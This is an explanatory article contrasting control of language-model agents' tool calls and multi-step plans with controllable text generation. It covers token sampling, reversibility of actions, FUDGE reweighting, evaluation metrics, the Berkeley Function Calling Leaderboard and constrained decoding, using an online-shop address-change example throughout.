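# Controlling What Language-Model Agents Do Compared with Controlling What They Write

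## Text, tool calls and plans as things to control

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. People who build products on language models want some control over the output, which for a long time was prose, such as a summary under two hundred words, a polite reply, or an answer that stays on topic and contains nothing dangerous. Researchers call this kind of steering controllable text generation. Developers have since connected language models to other software, so that part of a model's output runs as a command and changes a booking, a file or a bank balance. An agent is a language model that acts on an outside system through such commands, usually over several steps. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the history of the field as a move from modelling and generating text to solving complex tasks.

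One kind of control applies to an agent's text and the other to its actions. A customer-support agent can write a warm, clear and correctly spelled message about a parcel that is going to the wrong house.

### How a model produces text

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back in. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a text that begins with the token a. The model picks b as the likeliest continuation of a, then c as the likeliest continuation of a b, then d. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the steps:

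Pr(b c d | a) = Pr(b | a) × Pr(c | a b) × Pr(d | a b c)

Every choice becomes part of the context for all later choices, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes in the rest of the text. The formula doesn't refer to the world outside the text. The same procedure can produce a sonnet, a computer program or machine-readable data, because the vocabulary includes brackets and quotation marks as well as words.

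### How text becomes a tool call

A tool is a programming function that a developer makes available to the model, such as one that looks up an account, sends an email, or issues a refund. The developer describes each function in a schema that gives its name, its purpose, and the names and types of its arguments. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the software inserts these descriptions into the prompt as tokens, in a syntax the model was trained on. They take up room in the context, and OpenAI bills for them as input.

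A tool call is a request in the model's continuation to run one of the functions. Hugging Face's *Tool use* shows the raw output for a question about the temperature in Paris. The model writes a line of JSON, a plain-text notation for named values, between a pair of tags. The line contains the function name get_current_temperature and two arguments, "Paris, France" and "celsius". The user mentioned neither France nor Celsius; the model filled both in from context. The developer's software extracts the line, runs the function and appends the result, 22, to the conversation. The model then writes that the current temperature in Paris is 22°C. The function in this guide is a placeholder that always returns 22, so the model's answer does not reflect the actual temperature there.

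According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It can describe sending an email, but a tool has to send it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the resulting text as tokens generated by the model interleaved with tokens injected by outside software. Developers typically leave the tool's output out of the training objective, so the model learns to write calls and use the answers without learning to predict the answers.

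A tool call is therefore both text and a command. Its text can be more or less probable and more or less tidy, but the program that receives it may accept or reject it for reasons that may not appear anywhere in the conversation.

### How a loop of calls makes an agent

One call and one answer make a better-informed chatbot. An agent needs a loop, and Anthropic sets out the usual form:

1. The application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools.
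2. The model's output ends in one or more tool calls.
3. The application runs them.
4. It sends the whole conversation back to the model with the results attached.
5. The cycle repeats until the model's output contains no further call, or until something else stops it, such as a length limit.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines agents as models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". It distinguishes them from workflows, in which a developer's code fixes the order of the steps in advance. This difference matters for control because an agent's plan depends on what the model outputs as the work proceeds.

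The feedback also gives the agent information it needs for its next call. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) points out that documentation explains how to call a tool but rarely shows what the tool returns, although the agent may have to carry over an identifier, convert a unit or match a format from that output. The paper adds that a call that gets a response in one state of the environment may fail in another.

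### States, preconditions, effects and plans

Planning research has long had a vocabulary for such dependencies. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson used it in STRIPS, a 1971 planning program, and most later notations for planning problems build on theirs.

The state of a system is the set of facts about it at a given moment, such as the status of an order. A precondition is a fact that must be true in the current state for an action to be possible or allowed. An effect is the change that an action makes to the state. A plan is a sequence of actions for getting from the current state to a goal.

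For example, a customer of an online shop might move house and want a recent order sent to the new address. The warehouse packs orders with the status "pending" but not those with the status "held", so the shop's software allows an address change only while an order is on hold. The agent has four tools.

| Tool | Status it needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| find_order | Any | None; it returns the order's number, status and address |
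| hold_order | "pending" | Status becomes "held" |
| change_address | "held" | The new address replaces the old one |
| release_order | "held" | Status becomes "pending" |

At the start, the order is pending and has the old address. The goal is a pending order with the new address. The plan find, hold, change, release is valid because the order has the status each tool needs when that tool is called, and the final state satisfies the goal.

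Small departures from this plan fail in different ways. If the agent calls change_address straight after find_order, the software rejects the call because the order is still pending, even though the function exists and the order number, address and JSON are all correct. Making the four correct calls in the order find, change, hold, release fails at the same point. If the agent finds the order, puts it on hold and changes the address but never releases it, every call runs without an error and the address is correct, but the order stays on hold and the parcel never leaves. Any of these runs could end with the same polite message telling the customer that the parcel is on its way to the new address.

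The developer partly decides how much of this burden falls on the model. OpenAI recommends merging functions that always run in sequence, and a shop could combine the hold, the change and the release in one function. The example keeps them separate so that their order matters.

### Where the contrast comes from

In February 2024, Li, Hua and colleagues gave an early explicit statement of the difference in *Formal-LLM*, which also proposes a method for constraining plans. They observed that discussion of control had mostly concerned text, and said they knew of few works on controllable agents. They wrote that controlling agents puts the validity of plans and tool use ahead of text generation itself. Their example is a tool that colours black-and-white photographs. A plan that gives this tool text instead of an image cannot run, however sensible the plan sounds.

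The first half of that statement described the literature of early 2024 and is now dated. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes early research on whether a model could select a suitable tool and produce a valid call, but its own subject is the coordination of many tools over long tasks. The second half has held up better. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) makes the same point about sequences of calls, where a call that looks plausible by itself is not enough because the model must build and maintain a structure of actions across several decisions.

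| | Prose | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target of control | Tone, topic, length, safety | Tool calls and their order |
| Success | The text has the chosen properties | The outside system ends in the state that the user asked for |
| Judge | A reader, a second model with a scoring guide, or a simple count | Code that inspects the system, often with a reader or model as well |
| Cost of a near miss | Usually a slightly worse text | Sometimes a harmless error message, sometimes a wrong or half-finished change |
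| Undoing it | Easy until somebody has read the text | Depends on the action and on what has happened since |

The columns describe two aspects of one system as often as they describe two systems. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run, meaning everything the agent wrote and every call it made, from the outcome, meaning the final state of the environment. An agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For a support agent handling a refund, which could pass on either one and fail on the other, the guide proposes scoring both. A second model checks whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly, while code checks that the refund has the status "processed" and the support ticket "resolved".

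The row on near misses has exceptions. A reply of 105 words against a limit of 100 is nearly as good as one of 99, whereas an order number with two digits swapped identifies a different order. But small errors in prose can also be serious, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose, and agents often get a second chance. When the shop's software rejects an early change_address, the error message goes back into the conversation, and the agent can put the order on hold and try again. The harmful near misses are those the software accepts, such as a hold on a stranger's order.

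### What an agent can take back

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's situation into the information in its context and the state of the outside world, which helps explain why undoing differs so much between the columns. Developers can always roll back the context by cutting off the end of it, but whether they can roll back the world depends on the actions that changed it. An unsent draft exists only in the context, so developers can always undo it.

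*Task-State Governance* (2026) gives everyday examples of how far an agent can undo its actions. An agent can untick a checkbox on an unsubmitted form without leaving a trace. If it sends an erroneous notification, it can only compensate by sending a cancellation. It can neither undo a completed financial settlement nor compensate for it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration in *Can You Undo It?*: a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write that state back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. In the shop, the agent must still have the old address and already be allowed to put the order back on hold, and no courier can have received the new label. Even a technically perfect restoration can do damage. In their test of file recovery, a second writer edited the file after the agent did, and restoring the saved copy erased the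 second writer's legitimate work.

The same study sorted 536 real tools into five classes by reversibility. About 62% fell into the least severe class, for read-only calls, and 21.5% into the most severe, which includes deliberately sending content to outsiders. The labels are drafts, so these proportions are rough. When one of the two authors re-rated 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the rest were more severe. The proportions also reflect which tools are available rather than how often agents use them, and an agent may call a read-only tool fifty times for every email it sends.

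Current software has only crude ways to represent what an action does and whether it can be undone. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers flag a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, but Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that these flags are only hints. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and even rarer for external effects such as payments or deletions. It notes that two well-known tests of agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests pausing for human confirmation before irreversible actions.

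### "Harder" as a claim to test

Li and colleagues wrote that controlling agents and controlling text have different priorities, and reported that earlier attempts to apply text constraints to agents had limited success. They did not quite claim that agents are harder to control, and the limited success is evidence only that the older methods transfer badly.

Calling agents "harder" to control than text might mean that models miss the target more often when they act. Testing that requires a common scale, and there is no obvious way to compare a politeness score of four out of five with 60% of orders changed correctly. "Harder" might also mean that misses do more harm, and agents are at a disadvantage there because their external effects are difficult to undo. Anthropic warns that an agent's mistakes can propagate and compound over a long run.

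In other ways, actions are easier to control than text. The goal in the shop is easy to state exactly, and developers can check whether the agent reached it with one database query, which they can't do for whether an apology sounds sincere. Anthropic describes graders written in code as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, and says model graders vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against people. Developers can also use a clear check to train the agent, and Lambert calls reinforcement learning from task success the natural objective for multi-step tool use.

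However, exact checks can reject good solutions that a test's designers didn't foresee. In one flight-booking test that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution than the expected one, but the grader marked it as a failure.

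## How prose is controlled and scored

Controlling a language model's prose means shifting its word probabilities towards texts with a chosen property. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write this as replacing p(text) with p(text | condition). They also require the text to stay fluent, helpful and varied. In one of their examples, the reply to a request for gardening advice is "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which is on topic but ungrammatical.

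### Soft and hard constraints

The survey distinguishes soft control, which covers attributes such as sentiment and style, from hard control, which covers the text's content and form, such as its length or the words it must contain. Soft attributes such as politeness vary by degree, while a hard constraint, such as including an order number, is either met or not. A program can check most hard constraints by counting words or searching for a string.

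Language models meet some hard constraints, such as including required keywords, more reliably than others, such as writing an exact number of words. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT was given a few examples in the prompt. It wrote on the requested topic 88% of the time, matched the requested sentiment 90% of the time and used 98% of the required keywords. But when it had to continue a sentence with an exact number of words, from two to ten, it succeeded only 41% of the time, compared with 64% for a fine-tuned GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o similarly included required keywords in 98% of cases and avoided forbidden ones in 95%, but wrote the right number of sentences in only 73%.

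The difficulty in controlling length is mostly with counting. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) addresses this with a prompt that makes the model write a countdown in its visible output, so the running count is in context when it generates the next word.

### Instructions, fine-tuning and reweighting

The easiest way to steer a model is to put an instruction in the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals. In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared prompting with editing a model's internal representations and found that prompting worked about as well or slightly better.

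The best wording is hard to predict, though. On a formality scale from 0 to 9, the phrase that best got GPT-4 to level 3 was "highly inappropriate", and phrases chosen for other models generally worked less well. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the same rule in several wordings. The models complied 49% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" but 19% of the time with "Use no word count except N". For example, GPT-5.5 answered just "Au" for the chemical symbol for gold when its answer should have had five words. Human annotators nearly always read the two instructions as the same rule.

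Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so users don't have to repeat the instruction. Developers continue the model's training on texts that have the desired property, or use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that score well. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) points out two drawbacks: the model also picks up other features of the new training texts, and each attribute may need its own round of training.

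Their own method, FUDGE, leaves the model alone and adjusts the word probabilities while it writes:

p(next word | text so far, attribute) ∝ p(next word | text so far) × p(attribute | text so far plus next word)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The language model supplies the first factor on the right. A small classifier supplies the second, which is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if this word comes next. The formula is Bayes' rule without its denominator, which is the same for every candidate word.

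Suppose a shop wants formal replies and the model has written "Unfortunately, your parcel is". For simplicity, only two words can follow.

| Next word | Model's probability | Chance that the finished reply is formal | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stuck | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| delayed | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The products add up to 0.48, and dividing each by that sum gives the new probabilities. The sum is also the chance that the model would have produced a formal reply without steering. "Delayed" is now the most likely word, but the model will still write "stuck" one time in four. The software draws a word and repeats the calculation for the next one.

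The classifier has to judge a complete text from only its opening words, so Yang and Klein trained it on every opening stretch of each example, labelled according to the complete text. This lets the method prepare for later words. In one poem, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". The method could have written "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" ended the line.

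Developers can control several attributes at once by multiplying the model's word probabilities by those from one classifier for each attribute. Yang and Klein had GPT-2 complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets with a line that had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. GPT-2 never succeeded without steering. It succeeded 21% of the time with fine-tuning and 44% with reweighting by three classifiers.

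FUDGE can't guarantee that the text will have the attribute, because the classifier only estimates it and the method considers only the 200 most likely words at each step. Replacing the classifier with a rule that outputs only 0 or 1 turns the formula into constrained decoding, which blocks forbidden words. Constrained decoding suits rules that a program can check on an unfinished text, but not formality or topic. Reweighting is still used for such attributes, and *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) applies the same formula to keep a conversation at a learner's level.

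### How researchers score the result

Soft attributes are usually scored by the share of outputs that a classifier gives the intended label, but a classifier also labels nonsense. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) reports that its official classifier assigns a default label to badly degraded text, which makes accuracy misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 rated the outputs of one steering method that was supposed to write restaurant reviews. On average, they matched 0.8 of the three requested attributes, below the 1.2 expected by chance. Of 20 outputs, nine were word salad and the other eleven had drifted into other material, such as city news and essay fragments.

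Researchers therefore score fluency separately, often by perplexity. A second language model computes the probability of each token in the text, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Predictable text gets a low score, and unusual writing scores badly. In Yang and Klein's test, Shakespeare's lines had an average perplexity of 334, compared with 44 for text from unsteered GPT-2.

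Overlap scores compare the output with a reference text written in advance. BLEU, the best known, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference. "Your parcel is late" and "The delivery has been delayed" share no words, so either would score zero with the other as the reference. According to *Aegix Pulse* (2026), such metrics are often unsuitable for open-ended writing, where many different outputs may be equally valid.

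Human raters can recognise a good paraphrase but are slow and expensive, so language models now do much of the rating. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates fluency from 1 to 5 and labels sentiment, topic and formality separately. For the labels, Claude is told to accept broken or repetitive text, so only the fluency score penalises it.

Model raters also have weaknesses. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reviews studies in which the order and length of the answers biased model raters, and in which the raters often missed deliberate damage to a text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a model's verdicts from the scoring guide alone. When they reversed the text or the criterion, the verdict often stayed the same. Repeating the rating doesn't expose such faults. In *Aegix Pulse*, a model judge was fairly consistent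 from run to run but didn't always agree with human reviewers about whether a change had made the texts better or worse.

Some researchers measure how strongly a text shows an attribute. Zhou and colleagues asked for replies at ten levels of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. They measured conciseness by counting words. For the other attributes, GPT-4 compared replies in pairs and picked the more intense one, and the Elo system used in chess turned these choices into ratings. A reply rated 100 points higher should win 64% of comparisons, and human choices closely matched the predicted win rates. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" is rated about 860 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" about 2134.

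The main score is the mean error between the ratings that a method achieves and evenly spaced targets:

mean error = (1/n) × Σ |r_c − r*_c|, where r*_c = R_min + c/(n − 1) × (R_max − R_min)

Here n is the number of levels, c is the requested level (counting from 0), r_c is the average rating of the replies at that level, and R_min and R_max are the ends of the desired range. With three levels between 900 and 2100, the targets are 900, 1500 and 2100. A method whose replies average 1000, 1500 and 1900 misses by 100, 0 and 200, so its mean error is 100. Because r_c is an average, very uneven replies can still produce a small error, so Zhou and colleagues also report the spread of ratings within each level and a relevance score for whether the reply addresses the question.

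### What happened when one study rescored twelve systems

Different papers use different classifiers and test prompts, which makes their results hard to compare. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran twelve systems under the same conditions. They took most of the systems from a 2023 search of the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, and added two general models steered by prompt, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. The systems continued prompts from four datasets and had to match a given sentiment, a topic, a set of keywords, or a sentiment and a topic together. Lorandi and Belz used three classifiers to score each sentiment or topic and averaged the results.

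For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could set their own scores beside published ones. The numbers are percentages of outputs with the intended attribute.

| System | Attribute | Published | Rescored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| DisCup | Sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| DExperts | Sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| BOLT | Sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM | Sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
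| CAT-PAW | Sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| Prior CTG | Topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| CAT-PAW | Topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.31 and not statistically significant, though there are only eight pairs. The fall of DExperts to 50.5% is suspicious because, with two possible sentiments, a system with no steering would score 50%. A fault in the rerun could explain the fall as well as an inflated original result could.

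The choice of metric also changed the results. GeDi, a system that compares word probabilities under the desired attribute and its opposite, got the sentiment right 97.6% of the time according to one classifier and 81.0% according to another. Lorandi and Belz also compared perplexity with SLOR, a fluency score that corrects for how rare the individual words are. Falcon, prompted without examples, ranked eleventh of 13 sentiment entries by perplexity and fifth by SLOR. The two metrics agreed closely on the specialised systems, but not when the study included the general models. The study used no human raters, so it can't show which metric was right.

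Averaging the scores for two requirements hides how few texts meet both. The system Prior CTG got the sentiment right in 85.5% of texts and the topic in 64.9%, for an average of 75.2%, but only 53.9% of its texts had both right. Another system, Multi CTG, scored 50.1% on two sentiments and 24.9% on four topics, about what chance would give. Its average was 37.5%, but only 12.5% of its texts had both right.

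Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems consistently beat general models. The gap was small on sentiment, where Prior CTG scored 92.6% and Llama 2 without examples scored 90.7%, but large on topic, where they scored 84.3% and 55.6%. The two general models tested date from 2023, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

### What graded scores assume

These methods treat quality as a matter of degree, which suits tone and approximate length. *LARFT* (2026) describes tests that pass a reply if its length falls within an accepted deviation from the target. Under an exact limit, even a near miss fails. Zhan and colleagues asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. With the plainest wording of the request, Claude Opus 4.8 complied 82% of the time and GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, 63%. Across eleven models, the average miss was only 0.71 words, but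 half the answers failed. Six of the models were also given a range of 8 to 12 words, which they met 89% of the time, compared with about 47% for exact counts.

Scoring by classifier also depends on many different outputs being acceptable. A licence notice or a quotation has only one correct wording, and a long list of rules can leave very few acceptable texts. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 checkable rules, such as a word range, a fixed closing sentence, and lists of required and forbidden words. With 10 rules, between 59% and 94% of the essays met every rule, depending on the model. With 80 rules, almost none did, and Claude Sonnet 5's pass rate fell from 94% to zero. If its chance of breaking each rule had stayed the same and the rules had been independent, about 60% of its essays would still have passed with 80 rules. One likely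 reason for the steeper fall is that every required word has to fit into the same short essay, so meeting one rule leaves less room to meet the others.

A third assumption, that a local flaw does little harm to the rest of a text, does not always hold. One missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole letter. In Zhan and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to answer in five words but wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet here", and the needless "here" made the entire answer fail. Flaws can also spread as the model writes. In Eliav's test, some of the Qwen models' essays got stuck repeating clauses and never reached the required closing sentence.

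Graded scores are most useful when somebody can read the text before anyone relies on it. A method that works 80% of the time is very useful to an editor who can pick the best of five drafts. But a customer-service chatbot sends its replies straight to customers, so a customer may rely on a wrong refund deadline and miss the real one.

### The case that prose is the harder target

No program can certify that a piece of writing is good, so some people would conclude that prose is harder to control than actions. The available checks test substitutes for quality. For example, Yang and Klein's program, which checks metre, rhyme and sentence ending, passed 44% of their system's lines and 45% of Shakespeare's, and they warn readers not to take the similarity seriously. By contrast, a single database query can confirm the shop's address change.

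OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.2 fits this view. After weeks of complaints that the model's prose was harder to read than its predecessors', OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I think we just screwed that up", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026). He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, where success is often easier to check and so easier to train for. The decline may therefore reflect OpenAI's priorities as much as the difficulty of controlling prose.

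The argument is stronger about what can be proved than about how well models perform. A model may write politely nearly every time even though no program can prove it, and people often agree on which of two replies is angrier or more formal. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a database query, but it is enough to show whether a steering method works on such attributes. It helps less in judging whether an essay is worth reading, and classifiers and perplexity scores don't help much with that either.

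## What makes a single tool call correct

A tool call has a fixed form and a definite purpose, so a program can check it more strictly than it can check an essay. Some of these checks require only the tool's schema, but others depend on what the user wants, which a schema doesn't describe.

### Six conditions for a correct call

Suppose the customer who is moving house has order 48213 and wants it sent to 9 Mill Lane. The functions hold_order and release_order each take an order number, and change_address takes an order number and a new address. A correct call must meet six conditions, and each row of the table shows a call that fails one of them.

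| Condition | Failing call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | hold_order, with the last brace of the JSON missing | Error message |
| It fits the schema | change_address, with an order number but no address | Error message |
| It names a real function | update_address, which the shop doesn't have | Error message |
| It names the right function | release_order, when the order is on hold and ready for its new address | The parcel goes to the old address |
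| Its arguments have the right values | hold_order with 48231, another customer's order | A stranger's parcel stays in the warehouse |
| The request needs a tool at all | hold_order, when the customer only asked whether address changes are free | The customer's parcel leaves late |

The shop's software can't run the first three calls, but it runs the other three. Order 48231 exists and its number has the right form, so the mistake can't be detected from the call alone.

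A call that meets all six conditions can still fail because of the state of the shop. For example, change_address fails while the order is pending.

Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, counted how often a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, made each kind of error. Each of the 200 tasks offered two to four functions, and the model had to answer immediately. It got 44% of the tasks right. In 3% it produced no readable call, and in another 3% it invented a function. It chose the wrong function from the list in 30.5%, and the right function with the wrong arguments in 19.5%. About nine in ten failures were therefore readable calls to real functions.

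Models invent functions partly because they expect certain names. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models often write a plausible name that isn't on the list of available tools, apparently out of habits from training. Even with the descriptions left intact, a few spelling errors in the tool names reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool from 58.1% to 37.1%.

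They fix this by renaming the tools to suit the model. If a model keeps writing update_address, for example, the shop could rename change_address to update_address. They show the model a tool's description, ask it 32 times for a name, and keep the suggestion that most closely resembles the others. With the new names, Llama 3.1 8B made 80% fewer invented-name errors in one test, and its share of correct choices rose from 58.1% to 68.6% in the other.

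### How the Berkeley leaderboard checks calls

Patil, Mao and colleagues designed the best-known test of tool calls, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, to cover thousands of functions. Running that many functions would be slow and expensive, so for single calls BFCL mostly compares the structure of the model's call with a reference answer.

The comparison uses a syntax tree, which represents code by its parts. For a tool call, the function name is at the top, with a branch for each argument and its value. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) explains that the tree leaves out punctuation and whitespace, so two calls that differ only in spacing have the same tree. The checker compares the function name, the arguments and their types. If a task needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole task. Because the same call always gets the same verdict, *Notation Matters* (2026)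 rates BFCL as the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses.

Argument values are harder to compare, because the same address can be written as "9 Mill Lane" or "9 Mill Ln". In Qi's test, which used BFCL tasks, the reference answer could list several acceptable values for an argument, but a correct value that the test's designers forgot to list would still fail. Exact matching caused a similar problem in Chavan (2026), *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, where it treated "TechCorp Inc." and "TechCorp Inc" as different companies. Ten of the 23 errors it flagged disappeared once Chavan ignored case and punctuation.

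The first version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tested single and parallel calls, according to the guide of the same name from Gorilla, the project that runs it. The second version added functions contributed by companies and open-source developers, the third added conversations with several turns, and the fourth added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format.

A conversation usually has more than one good sequence of calls, so comparing each call with a reference would reject correct work. BFCL's multi-turn tasks compare the resulting state instead. The tasks build on 200 conversations with simulated services, such as a file system and a travel agency, and each user turn has a list of reference calls. The checker, whose code *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) describes, passes a turn if the model leaves the services in the same visible state as the reference calls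 do and has received everything those calls returned.

This check misses some mistakes. It doesn't penalize extra calls that leave the visible state correct, so in the shop an agent could look up three strangers' orders before finding the right one and still pass. It also ignores variables that the code marks as private, such as the file system's current folder. A model that moves to the wrong folder therefore passes unless a later call exposes the mistake.

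A model also fails a turn if it stops to ask the user "Shall I change the address now?" when the reference contains a call. The user's lines are fixed in advance, so nobody answers the question. No turn gives credit for asking permission, even if a developer wants the agent to confirm irreversible actions.

Patil and colleagues found that the best models of 2025 excelled at single calls but struggled with memory, long tasks and deciding when not to act. Other tests of single calls were harder for that year's models. On RoTBench, which has 105 test cases and 568 tools, Lee and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83.3% for choosing the right tool and 67.6% for identifying the parameters it needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.9% and 56.2% on the same two measures.

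Scores also depend heavily on how the researcher runs the model. In Qi's test, Qwen2.5-7B got 40.5% of the tasks right when it had to answer immediately and 84.5% when it could first write 16 tokens of reasoning. A small model's BFCL score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the set-up.

### How constrained decoding works

BFCL checks a call after the model has written it. Constrained decoding stops the model from writing a malformed call by blocking every token that would break the schema. It works in three steps.

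First, software turns the schema into an automaton, which is a map of all the valid ways to write a call. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) defines a finite automaton as a set of states, an alphabet, a rule for which states each symbol can lead to, a starting state and a set of accepting states. The states are points on the map, not states of the shop. The alphabet is the model's vocabulary. A text is valid if its tokens trace a path from the starting state to an accepting one.

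Second, before the model generates its next token, the software looks up which tokens lead onward from the current point on the map and masks the rest by setting their probabilities to zero.

Third, it rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one:

new p(token) = p(token) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

Suppose the model has started a call and is about to write the name of one of five functions. For simplicity, each name begins with a different token, and no other token has any probability.

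| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| update | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| change | 0.30 | Yes | 0.60 |
| hold | 0.15 | Yes | 0.30 |
| find | 0.04 | Yes | 0.08 |
| release | 0.01 | Yes | 0.02 |

The model's first choice was "update", the start of the name of a function that doesn't exist. The mask removes it, and the software divides the other probabilities by 0.5. The software then picks a token, moves to the next point on the map and repeats the procedure until the call is complete.

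The mask blocks tokens that cannot lead to a valid call, but it does not account for how likely the model was to complete a valid call after the tokens it allows. This can change the relative probabilities of valid calls. Suppose the model gives "change" a probability of 0.7 and "hold" 0.3. After "hold" it always writes hold_order, but after "change" it writes the non-existent change_delivery 90% of the time and change_address 10% of the time. Without the mask, it would write hold_order 30% of the time and change_address 7% of the time. With the mask, both first tokens are legal and keep their probabilities, but change_address is the only way to continue from "change", so the model calls it 70% of the time. Researchers have known about this distortion since at least 2024 and have proposed corrections, but ordinary masking does not include them.

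Constraining a model's output to JSON now slows it only modestly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured two models on a current serving program and found that constrained JSON slowed them by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. The choice of tool matters more for preparing the schema. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds per schema, while Outlines took 2 to 4.9 seconds on average, depending on the model.

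### What the constraint can guarantee

Constrained decoding guarantees the first two conditions, that a call parses and fits the schema, as long as the output doesn't hit a length limit before the final brace. It also guarantees a real function name if the schema restricts names to a fixed list. It can't guarantee the other three conditions. If the schema requires a five-digit order number, 48231 is valid even when the correct number is 48213.

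Developers can narrow this gap by making the schema more specific. Once find_order returns the customer's orders, the shop's software could rebuild the schema to allow only those order numbers. The model could not then put a stranger's order on hold, although it could still choose the wrong one of the customer's orders.

A strict schema can also hide missing information. If the schema requires a new address and the customer never mentioned one, a model that has begun a change_address call must still fill in the field, so it may invent a complete address that satisfies the schema. Without the constraint, it might have left the address out, and the resulting error would have prompted it to ask the customer.

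Constrained decoding needs the model's token probabilities at every step. This was a serious objection in 2024 for developers who used commercial models over the internet, because the provider's software picked the tokens. But providers can apply the constraint on their own servers. OpenAI introduced a strict setting for tool calls in August 2024, and Anthropic added one in November 2025, so their customers need only supply a schema. Qi still listed the need for access to probabilities as a drawback in 2026, and it remains one for developers who want a constraint their provider doesn't support.

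### How much validity adds to correctness

A constraint should help a lot if the main problem is malformed calls, but very little if the model picks the wrong function or arguments. Verma tested this on simple Python functions from BFCL's fourth version, in five runs of 40 tasks each.

| Model | Valid format before | Correct before | Correct with schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
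| Mistral 7B | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls every time, and the schema added nothing. For Qwen3-8B, it made another 15.5% of the calls valid but only another 5.5% correct. If the schema didn't change the other calls, about a third of the newly valid calls were correct, compared with about 62% of the calls that were valid from the start. Verma interprets this as the schema fixing the format of calls that were already right in substance, but the published results can't confirm it because they don't track individual calls.

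Chavan scored form and content separately for five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The models produced valid output on 11 to 14 of the 14 tasks without constraints and on all 14 with them. Content improved most where a model gave the right value in the wrong type. On a receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required numbers. The constraint prevented this, and their content scores rose from zero to full marks.

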